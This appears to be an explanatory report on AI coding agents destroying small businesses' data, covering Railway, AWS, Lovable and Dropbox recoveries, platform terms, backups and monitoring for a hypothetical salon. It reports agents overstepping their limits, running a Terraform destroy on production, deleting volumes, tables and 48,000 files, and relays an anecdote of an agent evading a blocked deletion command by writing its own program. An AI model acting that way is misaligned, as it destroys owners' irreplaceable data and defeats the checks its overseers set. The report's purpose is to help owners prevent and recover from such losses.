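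The other customer, siriuswitje (2026), wrote in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* that during repairs after an outage in May, Railway's own agent had attached an empty volume in place of the one holding 433 mebibytes of production data. Sam-a sent a bulk message about the outage, and an employee called chandrika passed the case to colleagues. After the customer's website had been down for a week, another respondent, mykal, wrote that the data was still on the volume, but the outage had corrupted the database's log of changes and this was stopping the database from starting. That contradicts the claim that the data had gone, though mykal did not address whether the agent had attached an empty volume.

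Mykal's repair instructions began with making a backup. The customer replied that the cheaper Hobby plan did not allow backups, and that the repair command failed because it had to run under a different user account. The exchange ends there. By then the customer had lost business during an important week, although the data apparently still existed.

| Customer | Loss | Cause, according to the customer | Who answered | Outcome |
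|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Production volume | Agent used the API | Chief executive | Data recovered |
| antjanlaban | Production volume | Own mistake through the API | Employee | "Permanent" deletion |
| docrocket-mad | All tables | Command inside the database | Unnamed, possibly a volunteer | Refused |
| denseflux | Database overwritten | Agent connected the wrong database | Bot | Refused |
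| siriuswitje | Database would not start | Outage, then Railway's agent | Employees, then mykal | Unresolved |
| jguilhermesl | All business tables | Mistaken command | Bot | Refused |
| pernorrgren | Contents of tables | Unknown | Bot | Refused |

### What an owner could have known in advance

An owner who read the documentation could have learned part of this. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and explains that customers can schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups. Before PocketOS ran into the problem, another customer, tlonny, had asked for a way around it in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The first reply was that there did not seem to be one.

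The rule about disaster backups was much harder to discover. Abdelwahab's article, written after the PocketOS recovery, lists their purposes as hardware failure, natural disaster and data centre failure. Deletion by an agent is not on the list, yet Railway had just recovered PocketOS's data after an agent deleted it. The franchise could reasonably infer that the backups covered more than the listed cases, although a strict reader might conclude that they do not cover a customer's mistake. It learned of the distinction between infrastructure and the database only when someone cited it in refusing the request. Its representative told Railway that the article "arguably created the impression" of more protection than existed.

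Customers could not check Railway's backups for themselves. In *Backup security / reliability*, char-perc asked where Railway keeps its backups and how it protects them, and the bot answered that the company does not disclose this. A later reply suggested upgrading to the enterprise plan. The customer pointed out that clients want an explanation of how their data is protected, which "we do backups" does not provide.

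Railway has since published a clearer guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, for the database program that most of these customers used. It explains which accidents each type of backup covers. For example, point-in-time recovery is for a dropped table or a bad update, and only a copy that the customer has exported survives the deletion of a volume or project. An owner who reads the guide before an accident can now work out which losses Railway will not repair. However, the instructions for exporting a copy are typed commands that few owners without training could follow.

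### What Railway changed

Railway made the main fix within a week. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would also stay recoverable for 48 hours. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Brody confirmed this to sungkhum, a customer who had read Crane's post. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups.

This protects against what happened at PocketOS, but it would not help the salon. The salon's agent deleted every appointment but left the volume in place, so there would be no deleted volume to restore. Even if the agent had deleted the volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, the 48 hours would have run out at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before the owner opened the calendar.

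Wiping a volume, which empties it without removing it, remained a separate danger. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a production volume. They were told that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" for a wiped one. Someone writing on Railway's behalf had promised in April that the company was separating backups from volumes, so that deleting one would not destroy the other. Yet in December 2026 the documentation still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

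Even a soft-deleted volume can be hard to recover. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a customer who deleted a volume by mistake in July 2026 and tried to recover it with Railway's command-line tool. The tool showed the volume as attached to a service and "Ready", but the customer could not open any files. Railway's bot explained that a soft-deleted volume is frozen and must be recovered through a link that Railway emails to the account's administrators. By then the data was gone. The customer had lost only test data and was comfortable with command-line tools. The salon's recovery link would go to the email address that the owner never reads.

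For losses inside a database, the useful change is point-in-time recovery, which now lets customers restore a Postgres database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks. Railway acknowledged in *Point-in-Time Recovery for PostgreSQL* that its Postgres backups had previously been only snapshots. An early version of the feature was available by 15 May, according to Railway's *Changelog #0290* (2026).

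Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* explains that a restore creates a second database and leaves the original running, which is what the salon needed. But the owner has to switch the feature on before the accident, because it cannot restore the database to a time before its first backup. According to Railway's bot, it also requires the Pro plan. Customers pay no separate fee, only for the extra storage and data traffic.

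The restored database can accept queries before Railway has finished replaying the changes. In *PITR restore accepts public connections while still replaying WAL* (2026), a customer describes opening one at this stage. It answered normally, with no warning that it was incomplete, and its newest record was about 15 hours too old. The customer was minutes away from declaring the recovery a failure. An owner who compared the restored calendar with her memory of Friday would have even less reason to suspect that she only needed to wait.

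Railway also wants agents to stop using tokens stored in files. It offers agents a connection that uses short-lived credentials, covers only the projects the customer picks and provides a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool. PocketOS's agent did its damage with a token it found in a file, and the new connection does not remove old tokens from an owner's computer.

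### The suspension of Railway's own account

On 19 May 2026, less than four weeks after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud suspended the account on which Railway ran its dashboard, its API and part of its network. The resulting outage lasted about eight hours, according to *Incident Report*, Railway's account of the event (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026).

Many customers' apps ran on Amazon's machines or Railway's own, and these kept working at first. But Railway's network relied on a system at Google for the routes to each app. The network had stored a temporary copy of those routes, and when the copy expired, visitors could no longer reach any app on Railway. Google restored the account about ten minutes after Railway found the cause, but Railway then had to wait for the disks, machines and network to recover separately.

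Google and Railway disagree about whether customers were warned before the suspension. Khanduri and De Arkland call the suspension incorrect and say it was part of an automated action against many accounts, taken without notifying individual customers. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Google was responding to a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had previously warned affected users. It is unclear whether Railway received such a warning.

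InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that customers could not fetch their backups because both routes to them, the dashboard and the API, were down. By Railway's timeline, the dashboard was unavailable for almost five hours. Most of the data appears to have survived, but during those hours an owner whose only copies were on Railway could not serve customers or move the app elsewhere. InfoQ quotes one business customer who made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud because of the outage.

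Railway plans to stop relying on Google for essential parts of its service, which should make another such outage less likely. Customers' ordinary backups will still be at Railway, and they can be restored only into the same project there. A copy kept outside Railway avoids this dependence. In 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 615,000 members, along with a duplicate of its data in a second region. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another provider. Members still waited about two weeks for access to their accounts.

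Persuading a small business to pay for a second provider is harder. In *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a user called document8n, who had read about PocketOS, asked how to prepare for a similar loss. Another user recommended sending copies to storage outside Railway. Document8n thought it "seems excessive" to set up and monitor one provider to back up another, and considered using storage inside the same Railway project. A Railway representative warned that this would not be a real backup if something took down the whole project. Yet the instructions for an automatic offsite copy in Railway's later Postgres guide tell customers to create the storage in their own project, and mention storage outside Railway only in brackets.

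## Three losses in 2026 and where the backups were

Document8n's doubts about paying a second provider are reasonable as long as the first provider's backups survive. On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev thought his backups were gone. An agent had deleted the production database behind his online courses, and the daily backups had disappeared with it.

Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose free courses in data engineering and machine learning have attracted more than 100,000 people. He has technical expertise and teaches the tool that the agent used to delete his data. His unusually complete post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, shows how much of the recovery depended on skills that the salon owner lacks.

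### One command at DataTalks.Club

Grigorev wanted to move a second project's website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which already hosted the course platform. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Terraform, a tool that builds and removes servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, and its "destroy" command removes everything listed there.

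The agent advised him to keep the new site separate. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so the site and the course platform shared one setup. He had also switched off the checks that make the agent ask before it runs a command, as he explained in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

At about 10 p.m. the agent ran Terraform on Grigorev's new laptop. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building a second copy of everything, about a hundred items where he expected five or six. He stopped it partway and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list of duplicates first.

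While the agent worked, Grigorev fetched the old state file for it to compare the two sets of items. The agent unpacked the file into the working folder, overwriting the new list, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then suggested running a single destroy command because that would be simpler than deleting the remaining duplicates one by one. He let it go ahead, and the course platform went down at about 11 p.m.

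Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but would not have destroyed anything valuable by itself. If the list had still contained only the duplicates, the same command would have removed them as intended. Grigorev missed the switch while watching the agent work, and the salon owner would not have known that there was a list.

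The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev stayed calm at first because AWS backed it up every night at 2 a.m. Then he looked for the backups and found none. AWS's event log recorded the latest one, but he couldn't reach it from the log entry. The command had deleted the automatic snapshots along with the database, which he had not known it could do.

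### What AWS still had

The data was restored about 24 hours later, and Grigorev counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of students' answers alone. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly describes the data as lost.

Grigorev's support plan did not let him report a technical problem, so around midnight he bought a better one, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff replied in about 40 minutes. They confirmed that the database and all its snapshots were gone from his account, but they could see a snapshot that he could not. After a long phone call, an engineer passed the case to an internal team, which made the snapshot visible to Grigorev the following evening, and he built a new database from it. By then he had rebuilt much of the rest of the platform.

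If AWS restored the 2 a.m. snapshot, any homework students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion would have been missing. Grigorev mentions no gap and writes that AWS restored everything.

The salon owner could have bought the support plan, the step that mattered most for recovering the data. She could not have rebuilt the servers and network or loaded the snapshot into a new database, and she would not have known to check the event log for evidence that a backup had existed. An agent could do much of this work, but it would be the same agent that had just deleted the platform, probably with the same access.

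### Grigorev's new safeguards

Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. He began adding protections while he was still waiting for AWS.

| Safeguard | How it works | Could the salon owner do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection | Terraform and AWS refuse to delete the database until someone turns the protection off | Yes, if her provider offers it and someone tells her about it |
| Nightly export | A script copies the latest backup to separate file storage that Terraform does not manage | Only with help |
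| Version history for exports | The storage keeps earlier versions of files that someone deletes or overwrites | Probably, once the exports exist |
| Daily restore test | Scripts build a database from the latest backup and query it | Only with help |
| Online state file | Every computer uses the same list | Only with help |
| Separate Terraform projects | Destroying one site leaves the other alone | She could ask for this when the agent starts a new app |
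| No commands by the agent | The agent proposes a plan, and Grigorev checks it and runs it | She could run the plan but not judge it |

Deletion protection would probably have saved the database on 26 February, because the destroy command would have failed on reaching it. Grigorev concedes that anyone with enough access can still turn the protection off, and an agent trying to finish a task might do so. He told Rootly about a social media post in which an agent was blocked from using one deletion command and wrote a short program that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but filters that look for particular commands do have this weakness. Neither deletion protection nor Railway's 48-hour undo period helps when records are deleted inside a working database.

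The restore test starts at about 3 a.m. every night, when a script creates a new database from the 2 a.m. backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second script counts the rows in one table to check that the database responds to queries. It then stops the database, so Grigorev pays for storage but not for computing, and the system deletes the previous day's copy. He always has a recently restored database he could put into service.

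Such a test would have passed every night before the incident, and the snapshots would still have been deleted with the original database. The restored database would have helped more than the test result, because it would not have been on Terraform's list. A simple row count is also a weak check. If the salon's appointments table were empty, a test that only required the query to return a number would accept zero and pass. Comparing each night's count with the previous one would catch this. By the time the owner opened the calendar on Monday, though, the weekend's test copies would already have replaced the last good one.

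The rule that the agent may not run commands protects Grigorev because he can read a Terraform plan, which the salon owner cannot. Grigorev told Rootly that he kept both projects in one AWS account to avoid extra work, but would separate development from production if he had a larger team.

### The Swedish television season

On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had wiped the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on the Swedish channel TV4 on 22 November. According to Örn's (2026) summary, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, the newspaper's sources claimed that the production company had let an agent into the server with the edited episodes and that the agent had deleted the whole project, destroying hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about an agent.

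The story that an AI agent deleted the show is probably false. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found that a person had deleted it by mistake, with no AI involved. TV4's investigation was not independent, but it is better evidence than an unconfirmed claim from a newspaper's sources. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation under the headline but then still tells the story as if an agent had deleted the show.

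The backup should have limited the damage, whoever deleted the episodes. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that it had failed, but Priestley does not report how. The copying might have stopped weeks earlier, or missed the folder with the finished episodes. A restore test would have exposed either fault. If the backup was on the same server and the mistake deleted both, a restore test could have passed beforehand, and only a copy elsewhere would have helped.

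The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. The salon's code is like the edit, which an agent could redo, while its appointments are like the footage, which is irreplaceable. An owner who has backed up only the code would lose the appointments in a similar failure.

The comparison is limited because finished episodes do not change. One good copy made on the day the editors finished would have protected them indefinitely, but a copy of the salon's database is out of date after the next booking.

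### William Baude's lecture notes

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages in his course documents and went to lunch. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, and he returned to a message in which it admitted the mistake, according to *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*, a report by the Russian radio station Говорит Москва.

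Baude got his files back through Dropbox and published the story as a public service announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. He resembles the salon owner more than Grigorev does, because he had delegated a dull task, was not watching, and had no reason to think it put a year's work at risk. The agent needed permission to change his files, and that permission evidently allowed it to delete them too.

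Dropbox keeps a folder on a computer matched to a copy on its own servers. Matching alone is poor protection, because a deletion on the computer soon reaches the server. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude's files survived because Dropbox also keeps deleted files and earlier versions for a limited time, and the agent could not reach that history. An agent logged in to Baude's Dropbox account might also have been able to erase the history.

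Version history works well for documents because each one makes sense alone. Baude could recover Tuesday's syllabus without changing anything else he had written since. But records in a database depend on one another. If someone restores the salon's appointments from Friday but keeps Monday's list of customers, an appointment may point to a customer who is no longer on it.

An owner also cannot protect a database by placing its working files in a Dropbox folder. The database program changes several files at once, and Dropbox may copy them at slightly different moments, leaving an inconsistent set. The program first has to export the data as a complete file, which Dropbox can then protect as it protected the syllabus.

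### The case for an independent copy

AWS's hidden snapshot and Dropbox's version history were useful because the agent could not delete them. An owner can deliberately set up the same protection by keeping an independent copy.

Separation has to exist technically, whatever the owner and the agent believe. According to Cross, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds in September 2026, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. The agent misjudged where the copy ended because of a Windows "directory junction", a folder that points to another folder. Having an agent make the backup does not guarantee separation either. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

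The salon's options would fare differently in different accidents:

| What goes wrong | Provider's automatic backups | Export in the same account | Independent copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes all appointments | Usable until they expire | Usable until it expires | Usable until it expires |
| The agent deletes the whole database | May disappear with it | Usable | Usable |
| The agent uses a token with full rights over the account | May be lost | May be lost | Usable |
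| The provider suspends the account | Out of reach | Out of reach | Usable |
| Nobody notices until every good copy has expired | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Large providers may already keep such copies, as AWS did for Grigorev and Railway did for PocketOS. But neither customer knew about the copy beforehand or could restore it without the provider's staff, and Railway refused other customers who asked. While he waited, Grigorev was planning how to continue the course then in progress. He expected the loss to be permanent for older courses.

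An independent copy is a second place from which customers' names and phone numbers could leak. If the salon makes the copy only once a night, it would still want point-in-time recovery for smaller accidents. The script that sends the copy also needs a credential for the second account. If that credential allows deletion and the agent finds it in a file, the copy is no longer independent. A credential that can add new copies but not remove or overwrite old ones avoids this, though setting one up takes technical knowledge.

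### Cyera's 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for controlling companies' AI systems, so it benefits if customers find the number alarming. Even if every case were accurate, the collection could not show how often agents fail.

Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of tasks, but a count of failures leaves out the tasks that went well. The 188 failures would be about one in 5,300 if agents with similar access had carried out a million tasks, and about one in 5.3 million if they had carried out a billion.

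The count of failures is uncertain too. Grigorev has a newsletter and Baude posted his story on X, but an owner who retypes her lost appointments without telling anyone would not be counted, and she may never learn that the agent caused the loss. A count can also include losses that agents didn't cause. A list compiled from the first day's headlines in October would have included the Swedish season, which no agent appears to have deleted. A longer list next year could mean that agents had become more error-prone, that more people were using them, or that journalists were paying more attention.

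Cyera's subtitle refers to "enterprise" systems, so the collection is a poor guide to the odds of a loss at a salon with four employees. Those odds affect how much the owner should spend on backups. Suppose an independent copy costs her $5 a month and would save her $3,000 in refunds, missed appointments and staff time if she lost the calendar. The copy pays for itself if the chance of needing it is above 2% a year. To estimate that chance, researchers would have to follow a known group of small businesses' apps for a year and count every loss, including those the owners never made public.

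## Lovable's terms and recovery tools

Lovable's current *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 15 August, leaves customers with nearly all of a loss like the salon's, even though most of them describe themselves as non-technical. An owner who pays the platform every month might expect it to cover part of the loss. Suppose the salon's app uses Lovable's built-in backend, which consists of the database, user accounts and file storage that Lovable manages for its customers.

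### What the owner agrees to

Under Lovable's terms, the owner alone is responsible for reviewing what the AI produces, and she is also responsible for the apps she builds and the data in them. She should not rely on the AI's work "without independent review and testing". Every action uses credits, Lovable's prepaid units, "regardless of the outcome", so she pays even when the work is wrong.

Lovable provides the service "as is" and does not promise that it will work or suit the owner's purpose. It accepts no liability for lost profits or business interruption, and it accepts liability for lost customer data only if its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the loss. Gross negligence is roughly carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake, and the owner would have to prove that Lovable was that careless with systems she has never seen.

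Two further exclusions cover errors in the AI's output and failures at the companies whose machines Lovable uses. Lovable could rely on the first if the agent deleted the salon's appointments, and on the second if a hosting company lost the disk. All these exclusions apply only as far as the law allows, which varies by country and type of customer.

The standard terms also bar sensitive data, including card numbers, government identifiers, biometric data and health records covered by US privacy law, unless the customer's plan or a separate agreement permits it. The salon can comply as long as its card processor, not the app, holds the card numbers. A clinic that stored patient records on a standard plan would breach the terms, under which it would also have to cover any claims against Lovable arising from those records.

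Lovable can change its terms by emailing the salon owner 30 days ahead. The notice counts as received even if her address no longer works, and she accepts the new terms by continuing to use the service. She never reads that inbox, so she would accept them without knowing.

### What the liability cap is worth

If a claim succeeded, Lovable would owe at most what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Softr's *Lovable pricing*, a competitor's guide, lists the Pro plan at $25 a month and the Business plan at $50, or $21 and $42 with annual billing. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives the same monthly prices.

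For comparison, three groomers who each see six dogs a day, five days a week, at $70 a visit would have 90 appointments and $6,300 in sales a week.

| Plan | Most that Lovable would owe after a year's subscription | Share of one week's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 0% |
| Pro, billed annually | $252 | 4% |
| Pro, billed monthly | $300 | 5% |
| Business, billed annually | $504 | 8% |
| Business, billed monthly | $600 | 10% |

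Many customers would turn up even if the salon lost its calendar, so it would not lose the whole week's revenue. If a third of the appointments fell through, it would lose $2,100, seven times the $300 cap on a monthly Pro plan. The salon would probably not recover even that $300, because the terms exclude lost profits. It would have a better argument for recovering direct costs, such as paying someone to re-enter the records.

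Lovable counts the twelve months back from the claim, whereas Replit counts them back from the incident. An owner who cancelled her Lovable subscription and claimed ten months later could count only about two months of payments, or $50.

Larger customers get somewhat more protection under Lovable's enterprise agreement. Its *Product Terms* (2026) warrant that the software will substantially match its specifications, but still disclaim loss or alteration of data. Customers who order support, which Lovable bills by the hour, can expect a response to a critical problem in about twelve business hours, with findings and an estimated repair time. If business hours run from nine to five, someone who reports a deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday should hear back by about 1 p.m. on Tuesday. The customer must also appoint a "superuser" with enough experience to handle its staff's questions first, and nobody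 at the salon could fill that role.

### Files on the owner's own computer

Lovable's *Desktop App Terms* (2026) address backups most directly. If the owner allows it, the desktop program's agent can create, change, move and delete files in folders she chooses, sometimes without asking before each action. The terms make her "solely responsible for maintaining independent backups" before she turns on this access. Lovable keeps no copies of these files and accepts no liability if the agent destroys them, even when the agent acts without her approval.

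These terms concern her own computer and do not cover who backs up the hosted database. They still matter to the salon because the owner is likely to keep downloaded copies of her data on that computer. If she later gave the agent access to the folder containing them for a routine filing job, as William Baude did with his lecture notes, it could delete those backups too.

### What the owner can undo

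Lovable saves a version of the code after every change. Lovable's *Revert and restore your project with version history* calls this "your safety net", but warns that reverting does not change the data. The owner can view very old versions but can no longer restore them.

The owner sees her data in a view that resembles a spreadsheet, and her edits there directly change the live database. When she deletes rows, Lovable shows how many she has selected and asks her to confirm. She cannot undo the deletion after that, so if she confirms 90 rows when she meant 9, she needs a backup to recover the rest.

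The agent follows a stricter rule when changing the database's structure. By default, it refuses to drop or rename a table or column, change the type of data a column holds, or add a required column without a default value. Instead, it looks for another way to get the same result. If asked to rename the groomers' "notes" field, it would add a "care notes" column, copy the notes into it and leave the old column in place. On Replit, the owner lost the notes by approving a rename she did not understand. Lovable's default would have prevented that, although it would have left an extra column in the database. The owner doesn't need to know what a column is for this protection to work.

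She can relax the rule in the setting "Execute backward incompatible database migrations", which few owners would change by accident. If she chooses "Ask each time", Lovable shows her the database command and waits for her approval, though she probably won't understand the command.

This rule does not protect the records. In July 2026 Lovable listed what its agent may do without asking, including changing the database's structure and adding data. The list had no separate permission for deleting records, and deletion is not among the changes the agent refuses by default. The agent might therefore empty the salon owner's appointments table without stopping to ask.

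She also can't safely practise in a draft, a version of the app for trying out changes before accepting them. Every draft uses the live database, so a test booking would appear in the groomers' calendar and a clean-up could delete real customers' records. Lovable (2026) used to offer separate test and live environments as a beta feature, but withdrew them for new projects on 24 March, planning to bring back an improved version. Replit, by contrast, had introduced separate environments after Lemkin's loss. Lovable's *Database & Supabase*, a page of common questions, suggests a programmer's routine of building a second project with its own database and repeating each successful change in the real project.

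### Daily backups on the built-in backend

Lovable automatically backs up the built-in database every day. On 18 May 2026, it announced that customers could restore any "recent" daily backup without contacting support and have the project back online within minutes. The backups are in a menu in the database view, so whoever restores one needs at least permission to edit the project.

The announcement does not specify how many days "recent" covers. Lovable builds its backend on Supabase's open-source software, but that does not entitle its customers to the seven days of backups that Supabase gives its own Pro customers. The salon owner can find out how far back her backups go by checking the oldest date in the list, preferably before she needs to restore one.

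A restore permanently discards everything that changed after the backup, including the salon's weekend bookings. Lovable's other tools offer a way to keep them:

1. She exports the bookings made since the deletion, and any new customers, as CSV files, a simple format that spreadsheet programs can open.
2. She restores the backup from the start of Friday.
3. She attaches the files in the project chat and asks the agent to add the rows back.
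4. She compares the number of bookings with the number in the files, because the agent doing the repair is the one that deleted the appointments.

The 30 bookings made on Friday before the deletion would still be missing, and she would have to reconstruct them from the card processor's records.

These backups are not an independent copy, because the "Remove database" button permanently deletes them along with the database, the users' accounts and the uploaded files. Running out of credits is less serious, but Lovable may pause the database when the balance is empty. The same balance pays for the agent's work and for running the backend, so an owner who asks for repeated repairs after an accident is spending the credits that keep her database running.

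The daily backups also have little contractual protection. The terms of service never mention backups, and they supersede other communications between Lovable and the customer. Lovable can change or discontinue features, with reasonable notice where practicable. An owner would therefore probably struggle to enforce the May announcement as a promise. Replit, by contrast, lists backing up the databases it manages among its duties.

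### Taking a full copy out of Lovable

The owner can make an independent copy without typing a command. According to Lovable's guide to moving an app elsewhere, she requests an export in the database settings, waits for an email, and then downloads the file from the project's storage. The download is essential because until then the export is stored alongside the original, and removing the database would destroy both.

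She can request one export every 24 hours, so even if she never forgets, she could lose a day of bookings. *Lovable Cloud to Supabase* (Kim, 2026) gives the other limits as 15 gigabytes for the database and 5 gigabytes for the exported file, far more than a salon's calendar needs.

The export contains the records and the users' accounts, but not the access tokens or the dogs' vaccination certificates. She has to download the certificates separately from the storage screen. On a paid plan, she can also download the code.

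Restoring from the export is much harder. The file is a compressed archive for PostgreSQL, the database program Lovable uses, and someone has to load it with command-line tools that support the right kind of compression. Lovable warns that a tool without that support can list the archive's contents but cannot restore the data. An owner or helper who checked the backup by listing its contents would be wrongly reassured. The guide's instructions load the data into a Supabase project, which the owner would then have to connect to the app.

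The salon should therefore also keep a CSV file of its appointments. It could not rebuild the app from this file, but on Monday morning the groomers could read it and phone customers. The car rental firms that depended on PocketOS got through their Saturday with records of similar quality.

Kim's company, Dreamlit, offers a free exporter that also copies the uploaded files and can save everything as a ZIP archive. The owner has to paste temporary code into her app, protect it with an access key and remove it afterwards. Dreamlit sells help with migrations and has an interest in customers moving to Supabase. According to Kim, the official method used to be exporting one table at a time.

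Owners looking for help may find conflicting advice. In its FAQ, Lovable tells customers who feel stuck that their data is "fully portable" through Supabase's own tools. Kim points out that customers of the built-in backend do not get the connection string (the address and login) that those tools need. Lovable also writes in the FAQ that "the reference material does not describe" moving a project from the built-in backend to Supabase, although Lovable's guide gives the steps.

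### Connecting a separate Supabase account

An owner can instead connect the app to her own Supabase account. Her backups then depend on the plan she buys from Supabase.

| Supabase plan | Daily backups the customer can restore |
|---|---|
| Free | No period given |
| Pro | Last 7 days |
| Team | Last 14 days |
| Enterprise | Up to 30 days |

Supabase now backs up free projects every day, but it still advises their owners to export their data regularly with a command-line tool and keep copies elsewhere. It does not explain whether owners who upgrade after losing data can access the older backups, so those on the free plan should act as if they had no Supabase backups.

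Any of the paid plans would keep backups long enough to recover the appointments the salon lost between Friday and Monday. Longer retention helps when a loss goes unnoticed for more than a few days. If the appointments vanished at the start of the owner's ten-day holiday, all seven backups on the Pro plan would show an empty calendar by the time the owner returned, while the Team plan would still have several from before the loss.

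None of the plans covers the vaccination certificates, because Supabase backs up only the database. The owner has to copy them herself, whichever backend she uses.

A separate Supabase account keeps her backups for a stated number of days, and on paid plans she can buy point-in-time recovery or restore old data into a second project while the live one keeps running. However, Lovable lists backups, monitoring, incident response and security settings among the duties that pass to the customer, and it cannot debug a backend it does not control. She also loses Lovable's spreadsheet-like database view and has to learn Supabase's dashboard. Lovable does not support moving back to its built-in backend.

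For the salon, the built-in backend with regular downloads is probably the better choice. The separate account has stronger recovery tools, but someone has to look after them.

### How Lovable compares with other platforms

Lovable's contract is similar to Replit's, including the twelve-month cap. But Replit warrants that its platform will perform as documented, and Lovable gives a similar warranty only in its enterprise agreement.

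Recovery tools differ more. Lazy AI, another AI app builder, told users in *I accidentally deleted data from my database* that it kept no backups and could not restore deleted data, and recommended that they run their own backup process. Bubble, an older platform for people who do not code, offers much stronger protection. According to *Restoring database backups*, it keeps separate development and live databases and records every change to both.

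Zite, another app builder, has a restore feature that would suit the salon owner. Before restoring an old version, it shows her sample records from that version and automatically saves the current database, so she can undo the restore if she picks the wrong date. Lovable's restore permanently discards the newer data, so a nervous owner who picks the wrong date could cause a second data loss.

### Whether the owner should carry these duties

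The best argument for Lovable's terms is that compensating customers for their losses would make subscriptions more expensive. If one subscriber in 50 lost $6,300 of business each year and Lovable had to pay it all, the cost would come to $126 per subscriber, or 42% of a year's Pro subscription. Careful owners and hobbyists would pay for the losses of businesses that kept no copies. Lovable also does not choose what people build and cannot tell what a day of their data is worth, since the same $25 plan might hold a birthday guest list or a firm's entire order book. Owners who expected full compensation might also take less care of their data.

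The argument against them starts from Lovable's marketing, which promises apps "with no technical knowledge needed" and a backend that "just works".

The contract then requires the same customers to review everything the AI produces. The salon owner can do part of this by making a test booking after each change and checking that next week's appointments are still there, but she lacks the technical knowledge to review a database command.

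A low price is a better reason to limit compensation than to leave prevention to the owner. Lovable sets the agent's defaults, runs the backups and decides what a restore discards. When it made the agent refuse to drop columns, it protected every customer who kept the default, including those who would never have thought to ask for it. It could likewise hold deleted rows for a few days before erasing them, and it could state in the contract how many days of backups it keeps. Neither step would make Lovable liable for the salon's lost week.

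## Who notices when an AI-built app fails

*Artifical Debt*, an October 2026 blog post by the programmer Brent Roose, describes a phone call from his cousin, who had vibe-coded a web app for a local basketball club a year earlier. The app had stopped working two days before an important game, and the cousin could not repair it, even with more prompting. Roose refused to debug an unfamiliar app against a deadline, and could only advise his cousin to keep prompting and hope that another agent would solve the problem.

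Roose's post does not give the cause, and he says he is unsure of the details because he was distracted. He expects more such calls as non-programmers' apps age and their technical debt (the later work created by building hastily) has to be dealt with. One call cannot show how often this happens, since people don't usually call a programmer about an app that works. But it illustrates a failure that a backup might not fix, because nothing in the post suggests that the club had lost data. The club needed an earlier warning and somebody who could find the fault.

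### Why an app can fail when nobody has changed it

The cousin may have changed something just before the failure. But an app can also break even if nobody changes its code, because much of what it relies on keeps changing.

The salon's reminders go through a texting service, and they stop if that service retires the method the app uses to send them. The web address needs a security certificate, a small file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right site and encrypt the connection. Certificates expire, and although hosting providers usually renew them automatically, a renewal can fail. Visitors then see a full-page security warning instead of the calendar. The app may also use an AI model to read the dates on dogs' vaccination papers, and the model's developer may withdraw it.

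An app can also fail as its data grows. Suppose the agent wrote the calendar page to load only the first 1,000 appointments, which was enough when it built the app over a weekend. At 90 appointments a week, the salon passes 1,000 in the twelfth week. From then on, customers can book and pay, but the newest appointments never appear on the groomers' screen. Testing that weekend would have revealed the fault only if someone had loaded more than 1,000 bookings.

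### What monitoring consists of

The simplest kind is an outside check, in which a monitoring service requests the booking page every minute or so and sends an email or text if several requests in a row fail. The owner only has to enter her web address. Oh Dear, a service that advertises on Roose's blog, offers to check uptime, security certificates and scheduled tasks every minute. The check has to run on a different hosting provider from the app. During Railway's eight-hour outage in May 2026, a check that also ran on Railway could have failed along with the apps.

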